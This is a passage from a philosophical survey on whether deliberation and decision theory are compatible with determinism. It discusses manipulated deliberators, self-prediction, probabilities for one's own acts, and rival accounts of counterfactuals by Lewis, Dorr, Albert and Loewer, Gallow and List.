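The two readings can give different results. Suppose a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has unlocked only the door he expects the woman to judge best. She can be 99 per cent confident that she will leave by whichever door she judges best. But one door is already locked, so if she holds the locks fixed, she must think that one of her two possible judgements would leave her in the room. She still seems able to deliberate about which door to leave by. If so, deliberation depends on her confidence given each hypothesis about her judgement, not on what would happen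 with the locks held fixed. Causal decision theorists might not share this intuition, since the case closely resembles Newcomb's problem.

### The manipulated deliberator

In *Pereboom's Defense of Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Widerker (2019) argues that Pereboom still cannot explain why deliberation is irrational in one scenario but appropriate in another that deliberation compatibilists accept. In *Deliberating in the presence of manipulation*, Cohen also uses a detailed example to ask compatibilists for a relevant difference between cases.

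Betty can press a left button to receive $1,000 or a right button to send the money to Oxfam. She has debts, but she knows that Oxfam would help people much worse off. She believes that neuroscientists have tossed a coin to decide which button she will press. While she deliberates, they will briefly strengthen or weaken her egoism. If they strengthen it, she will decide to press the left button, even if she judges that she has most reason to press the right one. If they weaken it, she will decide to press the right button, whatever she judges. She doesn't know how the coin landed.

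Cohen argues that Betty meets every condition that compatibilists have recently proposed but cannot rationally deliberate about which button to press. Pressing either button is consistent with her beliefs. She also believes that under normal conditions she would press the button she judged best. Pereboom included the phrase "under normal conditions" because people sometimes act against their own judgement through weakness of will, and they can deliberate while knowing this. Betty believes that her present conditions aren't normal.

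Cohen uses a principle about causal influence to show that Betty cannot deliberate. Suppose an agent believes that someone else will do one of two things, that she cannot affect which, and that one guarantees an event while the other rules it out. According to the principle, she cannot rationally deliberate about whether to permit the event. For instance, Alex is watching billiards on television. If the player strikes the cue ball to the left, the 14 ball will go in, and if he strikes it to the right, the 7 ball will. Alex cannot deliberate about which ball to allow into a pocket. Betty likewise has no influence over the neuroscientists, whose action guarantees which button she will press.

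Cohen then changes Betty's beliefs in stages. In the second case, she believes that neuroscientists programmed her at the beginning of her life. In the third, she believes that her community's training practices determine her choice. In the fourth, she is an ordinary person who believes in determinism. Cohen sees no relevant difference between one case and the next, and concludes that she cannot rationally deliberate in any of them. His argument assumes that determinism rules out the ability to do otherwise, and he says that deliberation incompatibilism is extremely difficult to defend without this assumption.

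Caruso starts from the ordinary case and reasons in the other direction. He believes that determinism is true and that he rationally deliberated one morning about what to wear. He is more certain of both than of any philosophical argument against them, though he recognises that an opponent will deny that his deliberation was rational. Since he also sees no relevant difference between the four cases, he concludes that Betty can deliberate in all of them.

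Caruso must then explain why Alex cannot. He answers that the causes of Betty's action pass through her own "agential structures" and produce the action through her decision, whereas nothing in the billiards match passes through Alex. Cohen anticipated this reply. He considered exempting the agent's own decisions from his principle, called the exemption ad hoc, and predicted a stalemate. Caruso doesn't find it ad hoc, because a deliberator's own decision is exactly what her deliberation is meant to affect.

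Caruso is right that Betty differs from Alex, but his condition may be too weak for decision theory. A decision theory helps an agent judge which option is best. Betty believes that her judgement will make no difference to which button she presses, so even perfect advice would be useless to her. An ordinary determinist, by contrast, believes that her action will depend on her judgement.

A defender of Pereboom could therefore replace "under normal conditions" with a requirement that the agent be reasonably confident of acting on her judgement in her actual conditions. Betty would fail this test, since she gives herself only a 50 per cent chance of pressing the button she judges best. Cohen says he constructed the four cases so that her beliefs about what would happen in nearby possible situations don't differ relevantly. But they do differ if, in the fourth case, she believes she would press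 whichever button she judged best. If she doesn't believe this, she isn't a typical determinist. However, the revised requirement also makes deliberation harder to justify for people who seriously doubt their own willpower.

Levy (2006), in *Determinist deliberations*, argues that compatibilists must show not only consistency but also that people can deliberate as determinists without great psychological strain. He thinks earlier examples failed to show this and offers one that he believes succeeds.

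### Why an agent cannot in general foresee its own choice

Epistemic openness requires the agent to be uncertain about what she will do. Ana meets this requirement because she lacks the information, time and computing power to derive her choice from the past and the laws. There may also be physical limits on what anyone could find out. There are also arguments that even an agent with far better information would remain uncertain.

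One argument relies on self-reference. Suppose a deterministic machine can take either $5 or $10. Before choosing, it runs a program to predict its choice, then takes the other amount, so any prediction the program prints is wrong. No program can therefore correctly predict the choices of every machine that can run it and respond to the result. Alan Turing used a similar construction in 1936 to prove that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

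But this argument doesn't rule out an agent predicting its own choice. A machine that always takes the larger amount could correctly predict that it will take $10 if that is the larger amount. To make this prediction, it would have to compare the amounts, which is also all it has to do to choose.

The physicist Donald MacKay argued in 1960 that no prediction is binding on the person whose choice it describes. Suppose a scientist has a complete description of Ana's brain and derives from it that she will keep her hand up. If Ana comes to believe the prediction, her brain changes, because her beliefs depend on its state, and the description is then out of date. The scientist could prepare another description that allows for this change. It would be accurate if she believed it but inaccurate if she didn't, so she would be right to reject it. MacKay concluded that there is no description that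 Ana would be both correct to accept and mistaken to reject.

MacKay's argument is convincing for a description of Ana's whole brain, but less so for a prediction about her hand. Ana wants the motion to pass and knows that it needs her vote, so she might keep her hand up whether or not she believes the scientist. In that case, "Ana's hand will stay up" is true either way, and she would be mistaken to reject it. The argument applies only to choices that depend on whether the agent believes the prediction.

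In the Game of Life, which came up in the forum debate, an agent made of cells in the grid could have complete information about its world. The rules are short, and a small starting arrangement of cells can grow into a huge and complicated pattern. The agent could therefore store a compressed description of the whole world, including everything it will ever do. The description entails the agent's choice, but the agent still has to work out what the description implies.

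The agent could try to simulate its world from the beginning. The grid updates all its cells in one step, whereas a computer built inside the grid needs many steps to update the cells it is simulating. If it needs 100 steps for each simulated step, then after a million steps it has simulated only the first 10,000. The simulation will reach the agent's choice long after the agent has made it. Sometimes a shortcut makes simulation unnecessary. A "glider", a small pattern that moves diagonally by one cell every four steps, will move 250,000 cells in a million steps if nothing gets in its way. The agent might have a similar shortcut for predicting itself, such as "I take the larger amount", but it would still have to find out which amount is larger.

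Both of the agent's options can therefore remain open in Pereboom's sense. One of them is inconsistent with the agent's stored description, but the agent doesn't believe that it is. The criterion in *sketch validity criterion for logical counterfactuals* gives the same result, because the agent doesn't explicitly know which option is excluded.

Standard probability theory, however, requires anyone who is certain of a statement to be certain of everything it entails. An agent that was certain of the compressed description would therefore have to give probability zero to every option it won't take, which would leave EDT's formula undefined for those options. To use its ignorance, the agent needs a theory of probability that lets it be uncertain about consequences it hasn't worked out.

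### Probabilities for one's own acts

An agent may have a good idea of what she will do without being certain. Ana, for example, could be 95 per cent confident that she will keep her hand up. This is compatible with Pereboom's condition, provided that she doesn't treat the matter as settled. The philosopher Isaac Levi disagreed that she could be in this position, using the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction" for his view that an agent can't assign probabilities to her own choices while deliberating.

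One argument for Levi's claim treats probabilities as betting odds. Suppose a bet pays Ana $1 if her hand stays up. If she is 60 per cent confident that it will, 60 cents should be a fair price. But she controls the result, so she could pay 99 cents, keep her hand up and be sure of a profit. The price she is willing to pay therefore reflects what she intends to do, or what the bet gives her a reason to do, rather than how likely she thought the act was beforehand.

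Levi also argued that these probabilities would make a theory of rational choice empty. Suppose Ana is certain that she will choose rationally. She then gives probability zero to every option that isn't rational, so she no longer considers those options possible. The theory was supposed to sort her possible options into good and bad ones, but only good ones are left.

Alan Hájek disagrees in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). He denies that we should equate a person's degree of confidence with her betting behaviour. If offering Ana a bet changes how confident she is, the bet is a poor way to measure her confidence, but she may still have had some degree of confidence before anyone offered it.

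Ana's neighbour is also a problem for Levi. The neighbour has watched her vote for years and is 95 per cent confident that her hand will stay up. Ana remembers the same votes and knows more about her own motives. It would be strange if she had to discard all this evidence as soon as she began to deliberate.

Levi's other argument also has a reply. Even if Ana is certain that she will choose the best option, she may not yet know which option that is. A machine that always takes the larger amount can give a positive probability to taking each envelope until it has looked inside them, and it becomes certain which one it will take only when it has nothing left to decide.

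The dispute matters because the standard formulas often use these probabilities. EDT needs them to calculate its conditional probabilities, unless we take those as basic. In Newcomb's problem, the probability that the opaque box is full depends on how likely the agent thinks she is to take one box:

q = 0.99 × P(one-boxing) + 0.01 × P(two-boxing)

If Levi is right, q has no value while she deliberates. CDT still recommends taking both boxes, because it does so for every value of q. But it has trouble whenever the best option depends on q.

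### Erasing what the agent knows

The ignorance view offers no obvious way to advise an agent who knows what she will do. In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Chris Leong proposes constructing a decision problem for her by erasing some of her knowledge. His main example is a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. A perfect predictor puts $1,000,000 in one of them if and only if it predicts that the agent will take only that box on seeing the money there. If she sees the million, she can infer that she will take only that box. Only one choice is consistent with what she knows, so Leong says it doesn't strictly make sense to ask what she should do.

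He therefore erases her knowledge of her decision and, because the contents of the box reveal that decision, her knowledge of the contents too. Two consistent possibilities remain. In one, she sees the million, one-boxes and receives the million. In the other, she sees an empty box, two-boxes and receives $1,000, so one-boxing is better.

The predictor has to work out what an agent would do if it saw the million, but a two-boxer can never see it. Leong solves this technical problem by having the predictor simulate the agent's response to an input that represents a full box, even if no such situation could arise.

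It is also possible to erase too much. Suppose that an agent who one-boxes will then be offered $1,000 or $2,000, while one who two-boxes will be offered nothing or $10,000,000. If we erase everything about how she decides, one-boxing no longer has a definite payoff, because we can't say which offer she will accept afterwards. Leong suggests comparing complete policies instead:

| Policy | Total payoff |
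|---|---|
| One-box, then take $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| One-box, then take $2,000 | $1,002,000 |
| Two-box, then take nothing | $1,000 |
| Two-box, then take $10,000,000 | $10,001,000 |

The best policy is now to two-box and take the $10,000,000.

Erasure also works for a machine that is offered $5 or $10 and knows that it always maximises its payoff. It can infer that it will take the $10, so it has nothing to decide. Leong would have it forget everything about itself except that it takes $5 with some probability p and $10 otherwise. Its expected payoff is 5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p, which is highest when p is zero.

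Leong offers no general rule for which knowledge to erase, and small changes to a problem can make a large difference. Suppose the predictor in the transparent version is right only 99 per cent of the time. An agent who sees the million can then consistently suppose that she takes both boxes, so nothing needs erasing. Leong would have her pick the better option, which is to take both boxes and get $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. Read literally, his method recommends one-boxing with a perfect predictor and two-boxing with a nearly perfect one. He could avoid this by erasing her knowledge of the box's contents in both cases, but he would need a reason other than restoring consistency.

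In a later post, *Decisions*, Leong explains why he thinks the subject is so confusing. He claims that people who haven't reflected on the matter assume both that they have libertarian free will and that the past and present are fixed independently of what they decide. He thinks science supports a third claim, that each brain state at the moment of decision allows only one choice. These claims cannot all be true, because if several choices are possible and each requires a different brain state, the present cannot be fixed independently of the choice. Leong resolves the conflict by giving up libertarian free will.

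Kapitan would question the claim about ordinary thinking. His hiker says he is free to take either path as far as he can tell, which doesn't commit him to any view about what the past determines. If most people think like the hiker, determinism takes away less than Leong supposes.

Leong instead imagines an agent outside the universe who chooses between complete, consistent universes, one for each option. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, one universe contains a one-boxer with $1,000,000 and the other a two-boxer with $1,000. The outside agent prefers the universe with the one-boxer. The predictor predicts only the agent inside the universe, so we can treat the outside agent as having libertarian free will without recreating the original problem.

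Leong acknowledges that this still uses the idea of free choice he wanted to replace, and he doubts that we can understand decisions without starting from it. A defender of the open future could take this as a concession. Leong can answer that the outside agent is only a device for ranking the options, and that using it doesn't require anyone to have such freedom. He raises a harder problem himself, which is that the comparison may be unfair. The opaque box is full in one universe and empty in the other, so the two agents seem to face different situations.

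### Whether ignorance explains every counterfactual

Some participants in the forum debate make the stronger claim that counterfactuals exist only because of ignorance. One argues that there is no real indeterminism in the world, and that people who believe in it are committing "mind projection", mistaking a feature of their own knowledge for a feature of reality. On this view, working out how a die will land is the same kind of problem as working out a distant digit of pi, because both answers are already settled and we just can't calculate them.

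The critic replies that some counterfactuals can come from ignorance even if others don't. Someone who hasn't seen how a die landed can suppose that it shows a six, but this is no evidence that the roll was determined. The critic adds that charges of mind projection are too easy to make. If the laws of nature are devices people use to keep track of events, as some philosophers think, then determinism is a projection too.

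The rejoinder succeeds against the stronger claim, but Kapitan and Pereboom don't need that claim to hold that Ana can deliberate.

Their conditions don't determine what she should expect from each option. Her knowledge is consistent with her lowering her hand and the motion failing, but also with her lowering it and the motion passing because the teller miscounts. To compare her options, she has to decide how much weight to give each possibility, and her ignorance of what she will do cannot determine those weights.

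## The case that physical counterfactuals survive determinism

Some philosophers think Ana's thought about lowering her hand is about the world and not just her own knowledge. On their view, there is a fact about what would have happened if she had lowered it, and she can be right or wrong about that fact. It remains a fact even if the past and the laws of nature rule out her lowering her hand.

Facts of this kind would give Ana the weights that her ignorance could not supply. In a version of CDT that Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper developed, an agent weights each outcome by her confidence that the option would lead to it. If we write "A > O" for "if A were the case, O would be the case", the formula is:

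U(A) = Σᵢ P(A > Oᵢ) · u(Oᵢ)

Suppose Ana values a passed motion at 1 and a failed one at 0. She is 97 per cent confident that the motion would fail if she lowered her hand, with a 3 per cent chance that a miscount would let it pass. She is 99 per cent confident that it would pass if she kept her hand up. Lowering her hand is then worth 0.03 and keeping it up is worth 0.99. This calculation requires "if Ana lowered her hand, the motion would fail" to be true or false in a world where she was never going to lower it, but it doesn't require two physically possible futures.

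### Why something has to change

Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, sets out the difficulty as an argument. Applied to Ana, it runs:

1. If Ana had lowered her hand, the complete state of the world in 1900 would have been the same.
2. If Ana had lowered her hand, the actual laws of nature would still have been true.
3. If several things would have been true, then whatever they jointly entail would have been true as well.
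4. The state of the world in 1900 and the laws entail that Ana's hand stays up.
5. So if Ana had lowered her hand, it would have stayed up.

The fourth premise follows from determinism. A determinist must therefore reject one of the first three or accept the absurd conclusion.

Someone who thinks that choice requires an open future might say that, if determinism is true, it makes no sense to suppose that things had gone differently. Dorr replies that we have no trouble making such suppositions about simple deterministic worlds that contain only objects such as billiard balls or dominoes. Given a description of how some dominoes are standing, we can work out which of them would make a bell ring if they fell. It would be surprising if this skill failed completely whenever the laws were deterministic.

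Counterfactuals also depend on context. In some conversations it is natural to say, "If Ana had lowered her hand, she would have changed her mind about the motion." Philosophers call this reasoning from an act back to its causes "backtracking". Someone deciding what to do usually needs the other reading, in which we keep the circumstances as they were and ask what the act would have led to.

### Lewis's small miracle

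David Lewis's solution was to reject the second premise. He compared possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. "If A had been the case, C would have been the case" is true if some world where both A and C are true is more similar to the actual world than any world where A is true and C is false. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, ranked what matters for similarity:

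1. It is most important to avoid large and widespread violations of the actual laws.
2. Next, we should maximise the region of space and time in which the facts match exactly.
3. Next, we should avoid even small, local violations.
4. Approximate similarity in particular facts matters little or not at all.

The ranking lets us compare different ways for Ana's hand to go down:

| How Ana's hand comes to be down | Violations of the actual laws | Exact match with actual history |
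|---|---|---|
| The past was different all along | None | None |
| A few neurons misfire just before she acts | One small violation | Everything before the misfire |
| The neurons misfire, and later events erase every trace of what she did | Large and widespread violations | Everything except a short period |
| The neurons misfire, and a second misfire makes the teller miscount | Two small violations | Everything before the first misfire |

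The second world is the most similar to the actual world. It has far more exact match than the first, avoids the third's widespread violations, and has one fewer violation than the fourth. The motion fails there because it loses a vote it needed, so Ana's thought is true.

The motion also passes in the fourth world, but the last rule gives this resemblance to our world little or no weight because the match after the vote is only approximate. People in the fourth world remember seeing Ana lower her hand.

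The misfire is a "local miracle", a small departure from the actual laws that lets a different choice follow the same past. It violates the laws of our world but not those of the world where it happens, because a world's laws must be true in that world.

On this account, the past is exactly the same until moments before Ana acts, so her choice makes no difference to 1900. It does make some difference to the very recent past, because her hand cannot be up at one instant and down at the next. There has to be a short transition, which the philosopher Jonathan Bennett called a "ramp".

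In *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, Gallow (2022) judges Lewis's standards of similarity unsuccessful. One problem arises if we take the state of the world an hour after the vote, change the positions of a few particles and run the laws backwards. Almost any such change leads back to a more disordered past, in which the minutes of the meeting and everyone's memories came together by chance. In such a past, Ana's hand could have been down at the vote. This world matches ours exactly from the altered moment onwards and needs only one small miracle, so it isn't clear that it is less similar to ours by Lewis's standards than the world where Ana's neurons misfire. If it is just as similar, we can no longer say that the motion would have failed.

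### Dorr's slightly different past

Dorr keeps the laws and rejects the first premise. He thinks that if Ana had lowered her hand, the world would have been different at every earlier moment, but until shortly before the vote the differences would have been microscopic, so recorded history would have been the same.

Lewis doubted that such worlds exist, because small differences tend to grow into large ones. In reply, Dorr first points out that our best deterministic theories are continuous. For any finite stretch of time and any margin of error, a history that starts close enough to the actual one stays within that margin of it throughout.

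Dorr then argues that the growth of small differences helps his account. Suppose differences in Ana's brain grow tenfold every tenth of a second. A difference large enough to move her arm at noon was then ten billion times smaller one second before noon. Worlds almost indistinguishable from ours until just before the vote can therefore differ greatly from it afterwards. Dorr thinks that whenever someone spins a roulette wheel, each number comes up in some of the worlds that closely matched ours until the spin. Since we can also model the firing of neurons as a chancy process, he expects that any medically possible pattern of firing in someone's brain likewise occurs in some of the worlds that closely matched ours until then.

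Some suppositions need a larger change. If a big comet had hit Washington yesterday, its path would probably have been very different for weeks or years beforehand. Dorr suggests that we can still keep the approximate history of the Earth fixed if we allow some unlikely events to stop astronomers from noticing the comet.

Dorr's main argument against miracles is about Frank, a philosopher of physics who has spent his career defending a true deterministic law. On Lewis's account, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, the law would have been false and Frank would have devoted his career to a mistake. Dorr finds this very hard to believe. It would also mean that Frank could always console himself after doing something foolish, because his life's work would have been wrong if he hadn't done it.

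Dorr's own account has a similar consequence. Suppose Lavinia has spent her career defending the claim that the first million years of history, together with the laws, entail that there is no glass on her lectern during a particular debate. On Dorr's account, if someone had put a glass there, she would have been wrong. Dorr finds this much less strange, because Lavinia's claim is about that very lectern. A person could spend a career defending a simple law, but the facts about the early universe that settle where a glass will be are too complicated for anyone to state directly.

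A follower of Lewis could reply that Frank's law would have failed in only one tiny place, so Frank would have been very nearly right. This makes the example less striking, but it is still odd that a glass of water would have made any difference to whether the law was true.

Dorr's account implies that the whole past depends on what Ana does. He denies that this is backward causation, because one event can depend on another without being its effect. Lewis needs this distinction as well. Suppose a bomb explodes in a flimsy building, which then collapses. For the building to have survived the explosion, someone might have had to reinforce it well in advance, whereas a later miracle could have stopped the bomb from exploding. Lewis's account then implies that if the building hadn't collapsed, the bomb wouldn't have exploded, even though the collapse didn't cause the explosion.

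Ana can't use the microscopic past either, because she doesn't know which particles would have been in different places and normally has no reason to care.

### Albert and Loewer's statistical account

The philosophers of physics David Albert and Barry Loewer also keep the laws and let the past vary, but they keep less of the past than Dorr does. They hold fixed the world's "macrostate" at the time of the choice, which is its large-scale features, such as temperatures, pressures and the arrangement of visible objects. They also hold fixed the Past Hypothesis, which is roughly a description of the highly ordered macrostate in which the universe began.

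A vast number of exact microscopic states are compatible with these two facts, and statistical mechanics gives a standard way of assigning probabilities to them. Some of the states lead to Ana's hand going down. The probability that the motion would fail if she lowered her hand is the share of those states, measured in the standard way, in which it does fail:

Pr(the motion fails | the macrostate, the Past Hypothesis, and Ana's hand goes down)

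This works only if her choice depends on details of her brain that are too fine to be part of the macrostate. Otherwise the macrostate would already settle what she does.

The Past Hypothesis addresses the problem about the direction of time by ruling out pasts in which the minutes and memories formed by chance. Albert and Loewer therefore don't need to build a difference between past and future into their rule for counterfactuals to explain why the future depends on our choices so much more than the past does.

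Their account preserves only the parts of the past that have left traces. The minutes of last year's meeting are part of the present macrostate, so last year's vote would have gone the same way if Ana had lowered her hand today. But suppose Atlantis existed and left no large-scale traces. Dorr points out that, on this account, we should be confident that Atlantis would never have existed if someone had raised her arm, because very few of the microscopic states compatible with the present macrostate have Atlantis in their past. He sees no good reason to accept this result when we could instead hold fixed the approximate course of history.

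### Interventions and Gallow's account

The computer scientist Judea Pearl and others evaluate counterfactuals using models of what causes what. A simple model of the vote has four variables, each of which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. W is whether Ana wants the motion to pass, R is whether her hand is raised, S is whether the other votes leave the motion exactly one short, and P is whether the motion passes. Two equations describe the causal influences:

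R := W

P := R × S

The symbol ":=" means that the variables on the right causally determine the one on the left. In the actual case, W and S are both 1, so R and P are 1 as well.

If we learned that Ana's hand was down, we would use the first equation to infer that she didn't want the motion to pass. To find out what would have happened if she had lowered it, we instead intervene by deleting the first equation, setting R to 0 and leaving W and S as they were. The second equation then gives P = 0, so the motion fails. In general, we hold fixed everything that the act doesn't causally influence and let its effects vary.

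Deleting an equation looks rather like a miracle, because Ana's hand no longer does what her wishes would normally make it do. This isn't a problem in a small model, because something outside the model could have moved her hand. But Pearl himself observed that interventions disappear once a model includes the whole universe, and a determinist can ask what would be left to intervene.

Gallow thinks that if Ana had lowered her hand, no law would have failed. He also thinks that if she had lowered her hand, the initial state of the universe would have been the same. He avoids the absurd conclusion by rejecting the argument's third premise, so he doesn't have to say that if she had lowered her hand, both would have been true together.

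To support the first claim, he has to show that Ana's choice doesn't causally influence whether a law fails. He tests for influence by looking at worlds that are "not too different" from ours, including several in which Ana does what she actually does. He explains why he needs several with the example of the Defenestration of Prague in 1618, which would not have happened if Jesus had not been born. Jesus's birth still didn't directly determine that it would happen, since Jesus could easily have been born in a slightly different way, and history might then have gone very differently. We see this only if we consider other ways Jesus might have been born.

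The same method applied to Ana gives the following results, depending on whether we reach nearby worlds by small miracles or by small changes to the past:

| | Nearby worlds reached by miracles | Nearby worlds reached by different pasts |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's hand is down | A law fails | No law fails |
| Ana's hand is up, as in the actual world | No law fails | No law fails |
| Ana's hand is up, but in a slightly different way | A law fails | No law fails |

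Her choice influences whether a law fails only if that varies with the position of her hand. In the first column, a law can fail or not fail while her hand is up, so the position of her hand doesn't determine whether one fails. In the second column, whether a law fails never varies. Gallow concludes that her choice has no influence in either case. A parallel argument shows that her choice doesn't influence the initial state of the universe.

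Gallow requires that the variables in a model can take every combination of values, so we can't refute him by putting Ana's choice, the laws and the initial state into one model. If no law fails and the initial state is the actual one, Ana's hand must be up, which rules out some combinations. His theory therefore doesn't settle whether the laws and the initial state would *both* have been the same.

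Gallow is also unsure whether that combination is outside her control. He points to the coin example that raised a problem for van Inwagen's rules of inference, in which Ana controls a combination of two things without controlling either one.

In *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, Wolfgang Schwarz raises eleven objections. One is that the actual world is surely more similar to itself than to any world with a miracle in it, so "not too different" can't simply mean similar. Gallow agrees that the phrase expresses a technical notion, which he introduced for his theory of causal influence. Schwarz would still like an independent reason to understand the phrase this way, since Gallow's result depends on it.

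Another objection uses an example from Bennett. A dam bursts, and the water sweeps several cars off a valley road. If there had been no cars on the road at that moment, nobody would have held an inquiry into how they had vanished. But if we intervene only on whether the cars are on the road, we leave in place the fact that they drove onto it a minute earlier, so they would have vanished and there would have been an inquiry. Gallow replied that variables carry presuppositions, which limit the situations we consider when we change the variables' values, but Schwarz didn't see how this solved the problem.

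Schwarz also asks why two correct models of parts of the world can't be combined into a larger one. Gallow hopes that someone will develop models that allow variables to overlap. But if such a model could include Ana's choice, the laws and the initial state, then changing her choice to lowering her hand would break a law, change the initial state or produce an impossible result, and Gallow wanted to avoid all three. *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* therefore implies that his account works only if the research he recommends fails.

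All four accounts imply that the motion would have failed, but for different reasons:

| | What stays the same | What differs | Does the past depend on Ana's choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | The exact past until just before she acts | A law fails in one small place | Only in the last few moments |
| Dorr | The laws and the approximate past | Microscopic facts at every earlier time | Yes, but only microscopically until shortly before she acts |
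| Albert and Loewer | The laws, the present macrostate and the Past Hypothesis | The exact microscopic state | Yes, and this can include large events that left no trace |
| Gallow | Everything her choice doesn't causally influence | The effects of her choice | No |

For most decisions, then, an agent doesn't need to know which account is right. The difference matters when she cares about the laws or the distant past for their own sake, as in Ahmed's bets.

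### Whether Ana can break a law

Van Inwagen's Consequence Argument concerns what Ana can do, not what would have happened. In his 1981 reply, Lewis supposed that determinism was true and that he had just put his hand on his desk. He claimed that he could have raised his hand instead, and that if he had, a law would have been broken. Uzquiano's *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* quotes the response Lewis imagined from an opponent, who marvels at this power over the laws of nature and asks whether Lewis can also bend spoons.

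Lewis answered by distinguishing two abilities:

- In the weak sense, Ana can break a law if she can do something such that, if she did it, a law would be broken.
- In the strong sense, she can break a law if she can do something such that her act, or an event it caused, would itself break the law.

Lewis claimed only the weak ability. If Ana had lowered her hand, a few neurons would have misfired first. The misfire would have broken the law, but her act would not have caused the misfire, because the misfire would have happened before it. Throwing a stone faster than light would require the strong ability, which he agreed nobody has.

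Šuster explains in *Arguing about Free Will* that the two senses block the Consequence Argument in different places. Suppose first that "no one has a choice about p" means that no one could have made p false even in the weak sense. Then line 6, which states that no one has a choice about the laws, is false because Ana could have lowered her hand.

Suppose instead that it means no one could have made p false in the strong sense. Line 6 is then true. Line 5, that no one has a choice about "if the laws are true, Ana's hand stays up", is also true. To make that conditional false, Ana would have to lower her hand while the laws remained true, but on Lewis's account the laws would not have remained true if she had lowered it. The conclusion is false, however, because lowering her hand would itself make "Ana's hand stays up" false. So Beta leads from true premises to a false conclusion.

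According to *Lewis on what we can do* (Pruss 2010), Lewis has to deny that I can make B happen whenever I can do A and B would be the case if I did. There are good reasons to deny this anyway. Ana can go home early, and the sun would still rise tomorrow if she did, but she can't make the sun rise. The principle is more tempting when B doesn't actually happen, such as a miracle. In that case Lewis has to rely on his claim that the miracle would come before the act.

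That claim is open to question. Lewis's ranking favours late miracles because they leave more of history unchanged. If the latest suitable miracle were Ana's decision itself, something she did would break a law, and she would have the strong ability after all.

Beebee (2018), in *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, raises a related objection. She defends Lewis against the charge that acting freely in a deterministic world requires an ability to perform miracles, but she argues that his view of laws doesn't let him rule out that we have it. Lewis thought that laws are the generalisations in the best summary of everything that happens, and a summary doesn't force anyone to do anything. If the laws don't prevent Ana from lowering her hand, it is hard to see how they could prevent her from throwing a stone faster than light.

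Beebee thinks the solution is a broadly conditional account of abilities, on which what someone can do depends on what she would do in certain circumstances. For example, Ana would lower her hand if she tried to, but no stone would travel faster than light however hard she tried to throw it. Incompatibilists tend to reject such accounts because the past may also rule out her trying.

A decision theorist has less reason to worry about this. Ana needs to compare the acts she would perform if she chose them, and the conditional account picks out those acts. Skye, the sceptic who was deciding whether to run or swim, can use the account too. She needed "if I decided to swim, I would swim" to be true even if the past determined that she would decide to run, and it can be true on each of the four accounts.

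Dorr also uses the argument about what would have happened against the Consequence Argument. Almost nobody accepts that Ana's hand would have stayed up if she had lowered it, so one of the premises about the past, the laws and what they entail must be false. The Consequence Argument relies on similar claims about what she is able to do, so anyone who rejects a premise of the first argument needs a special reason to keep its counterpart in the second. Dorr would reject the premise about the past, which corresponds to van Inwagen's line 4.

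### Possibilities at the level of agents

Some compatibilists argue that Ana has several possible futures even in a deterministic world, provided we describe her as a person rather than as a collection of particles.

Christopher Taylor and Daniel Dennett defended a view of this kind in 2002, using an example from the philosopher J. L. Austin. A golfer misses a short putt and says he could have holed it. Austin took him to mean that he could have holed it in exactly the same conditions. Taylor and Dennett think we would learn nothing about his ability from an exact repetition, and should instead consider situations that differ slightly, perhaps in the breeze or in his grip, and see whether the ball goes in. By the same test, Ana could have lowered her hand if she does so in suitable situations very similar to the actual one.

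Christian List defined "could have done otherwise" more formally in 2014. Each exact physical state of the world realises an "agential" state, which describes what people believe, want and do, and many physical states can realise the same one. On his definition, Ana could have done otherwise if some physically possible history has the same agential states as the actual one up to the moment of choice and then contains a different action.

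Suppose that three physical states can realise the same agential state just before the vote:

| Physical state | Agential state | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ | Ana wants the motion to pass and is thinking about lowering her hand | Her hand stays up |
| s₂ | The same | Her hand stays up |
| s₃ | The same | Her hand goes down |

The physics is deterministic because each physical state has only one possible future, but the agential state has two, so Ana could have done otherwise even if the actual physical state is s₁. This doesn't depend on what anyone knows. An observer who knew the physical state was s₁ would know her hand would stay up, but the agential state would still have two possible futures.

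Incompatibilists object that this doesn't answer their question, which is whether Ana, with her actual past, could have lowered her hand. The third row shows only that someone with the same beliefs and wishes but a slightly different brain would have lowered hers. If s₁ and the laws guarantee that Ana's hand stays up, leaving s₁ out of the description doesn't give her another option.

List replies that choices exist only at the agential level. Physics has no concept of an agent or an action, so he thinks we shouldn't use physical states to decide what an agent can do. This is a reasonable account of how people ordinarily talk about abilities, but it is less convincing as an answer to van Inwagen. His argument requires only that the physical facts entail where Ana's hand will be, whether or not physics has a concept of action.

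The definition gives decision theory several possible acts but doesn't determine what would follow from each. The motion might fail in some of the physical states where Ana's hand goes down, and the teller might miscount in others. Ana still needs a way to weight these states, such as Albert and Loewer's probabilities.

Reliable predictions make the choice of description important. Suppose a machine has scanned Ana's brain and printed a card predicting that her hand will stay up, and the laws guarantee that the machine is never wrong. If our description includes the card, her hand stays up in every physically possible history that fits the description, so she has no alternative. We can restore the alternative by describing only her mental states, but then whether she could have done otherwise depends on whether we mention the card.

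This case also raises a difficulty for Dorr's account. No world with the actual laws contains both this card and a lowered hand, so the account implies that if Ana had lowered her hand, the card, a visible object, would have been different before she acted. On Lewis's account, the card would have been the same and the prediction would have been wrong.

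## The case for doing without counterfactuals

Followers of evidential decision theory (EDT) ask what Ana should expect given that she lowers her hand, which is a question about the actual world. They don't need to say what the card would have shown if she had lowered her hand. If she hasn't read the card and is sure the machine is never wrong, she should expect the machine to have predicted a lowered hand.

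They treat the vote in the same way. Suppose Ana has these probabilities before she makes up her mind:

| | Motion passes | Motion fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her hand stays up | 0.9405 | 0.0095 | 0.95 |
| Her hand goes down | 0.0015 | 0.0485 | 0.05 |

The probability that the motion passes is 0.9405 / 0.95 = 0.99 given that her hand stays up, and 0.0015 / 0.05 = 0.03 given that it goes down. On the same scale as before, these are also the values of her two options, and they match those from the causal formula. But every number in the table is her confidence in something that, for all she knows, will actually happen. She doesn't need two physically possible futures or a theory of what would have happened if she had acted otherwise.

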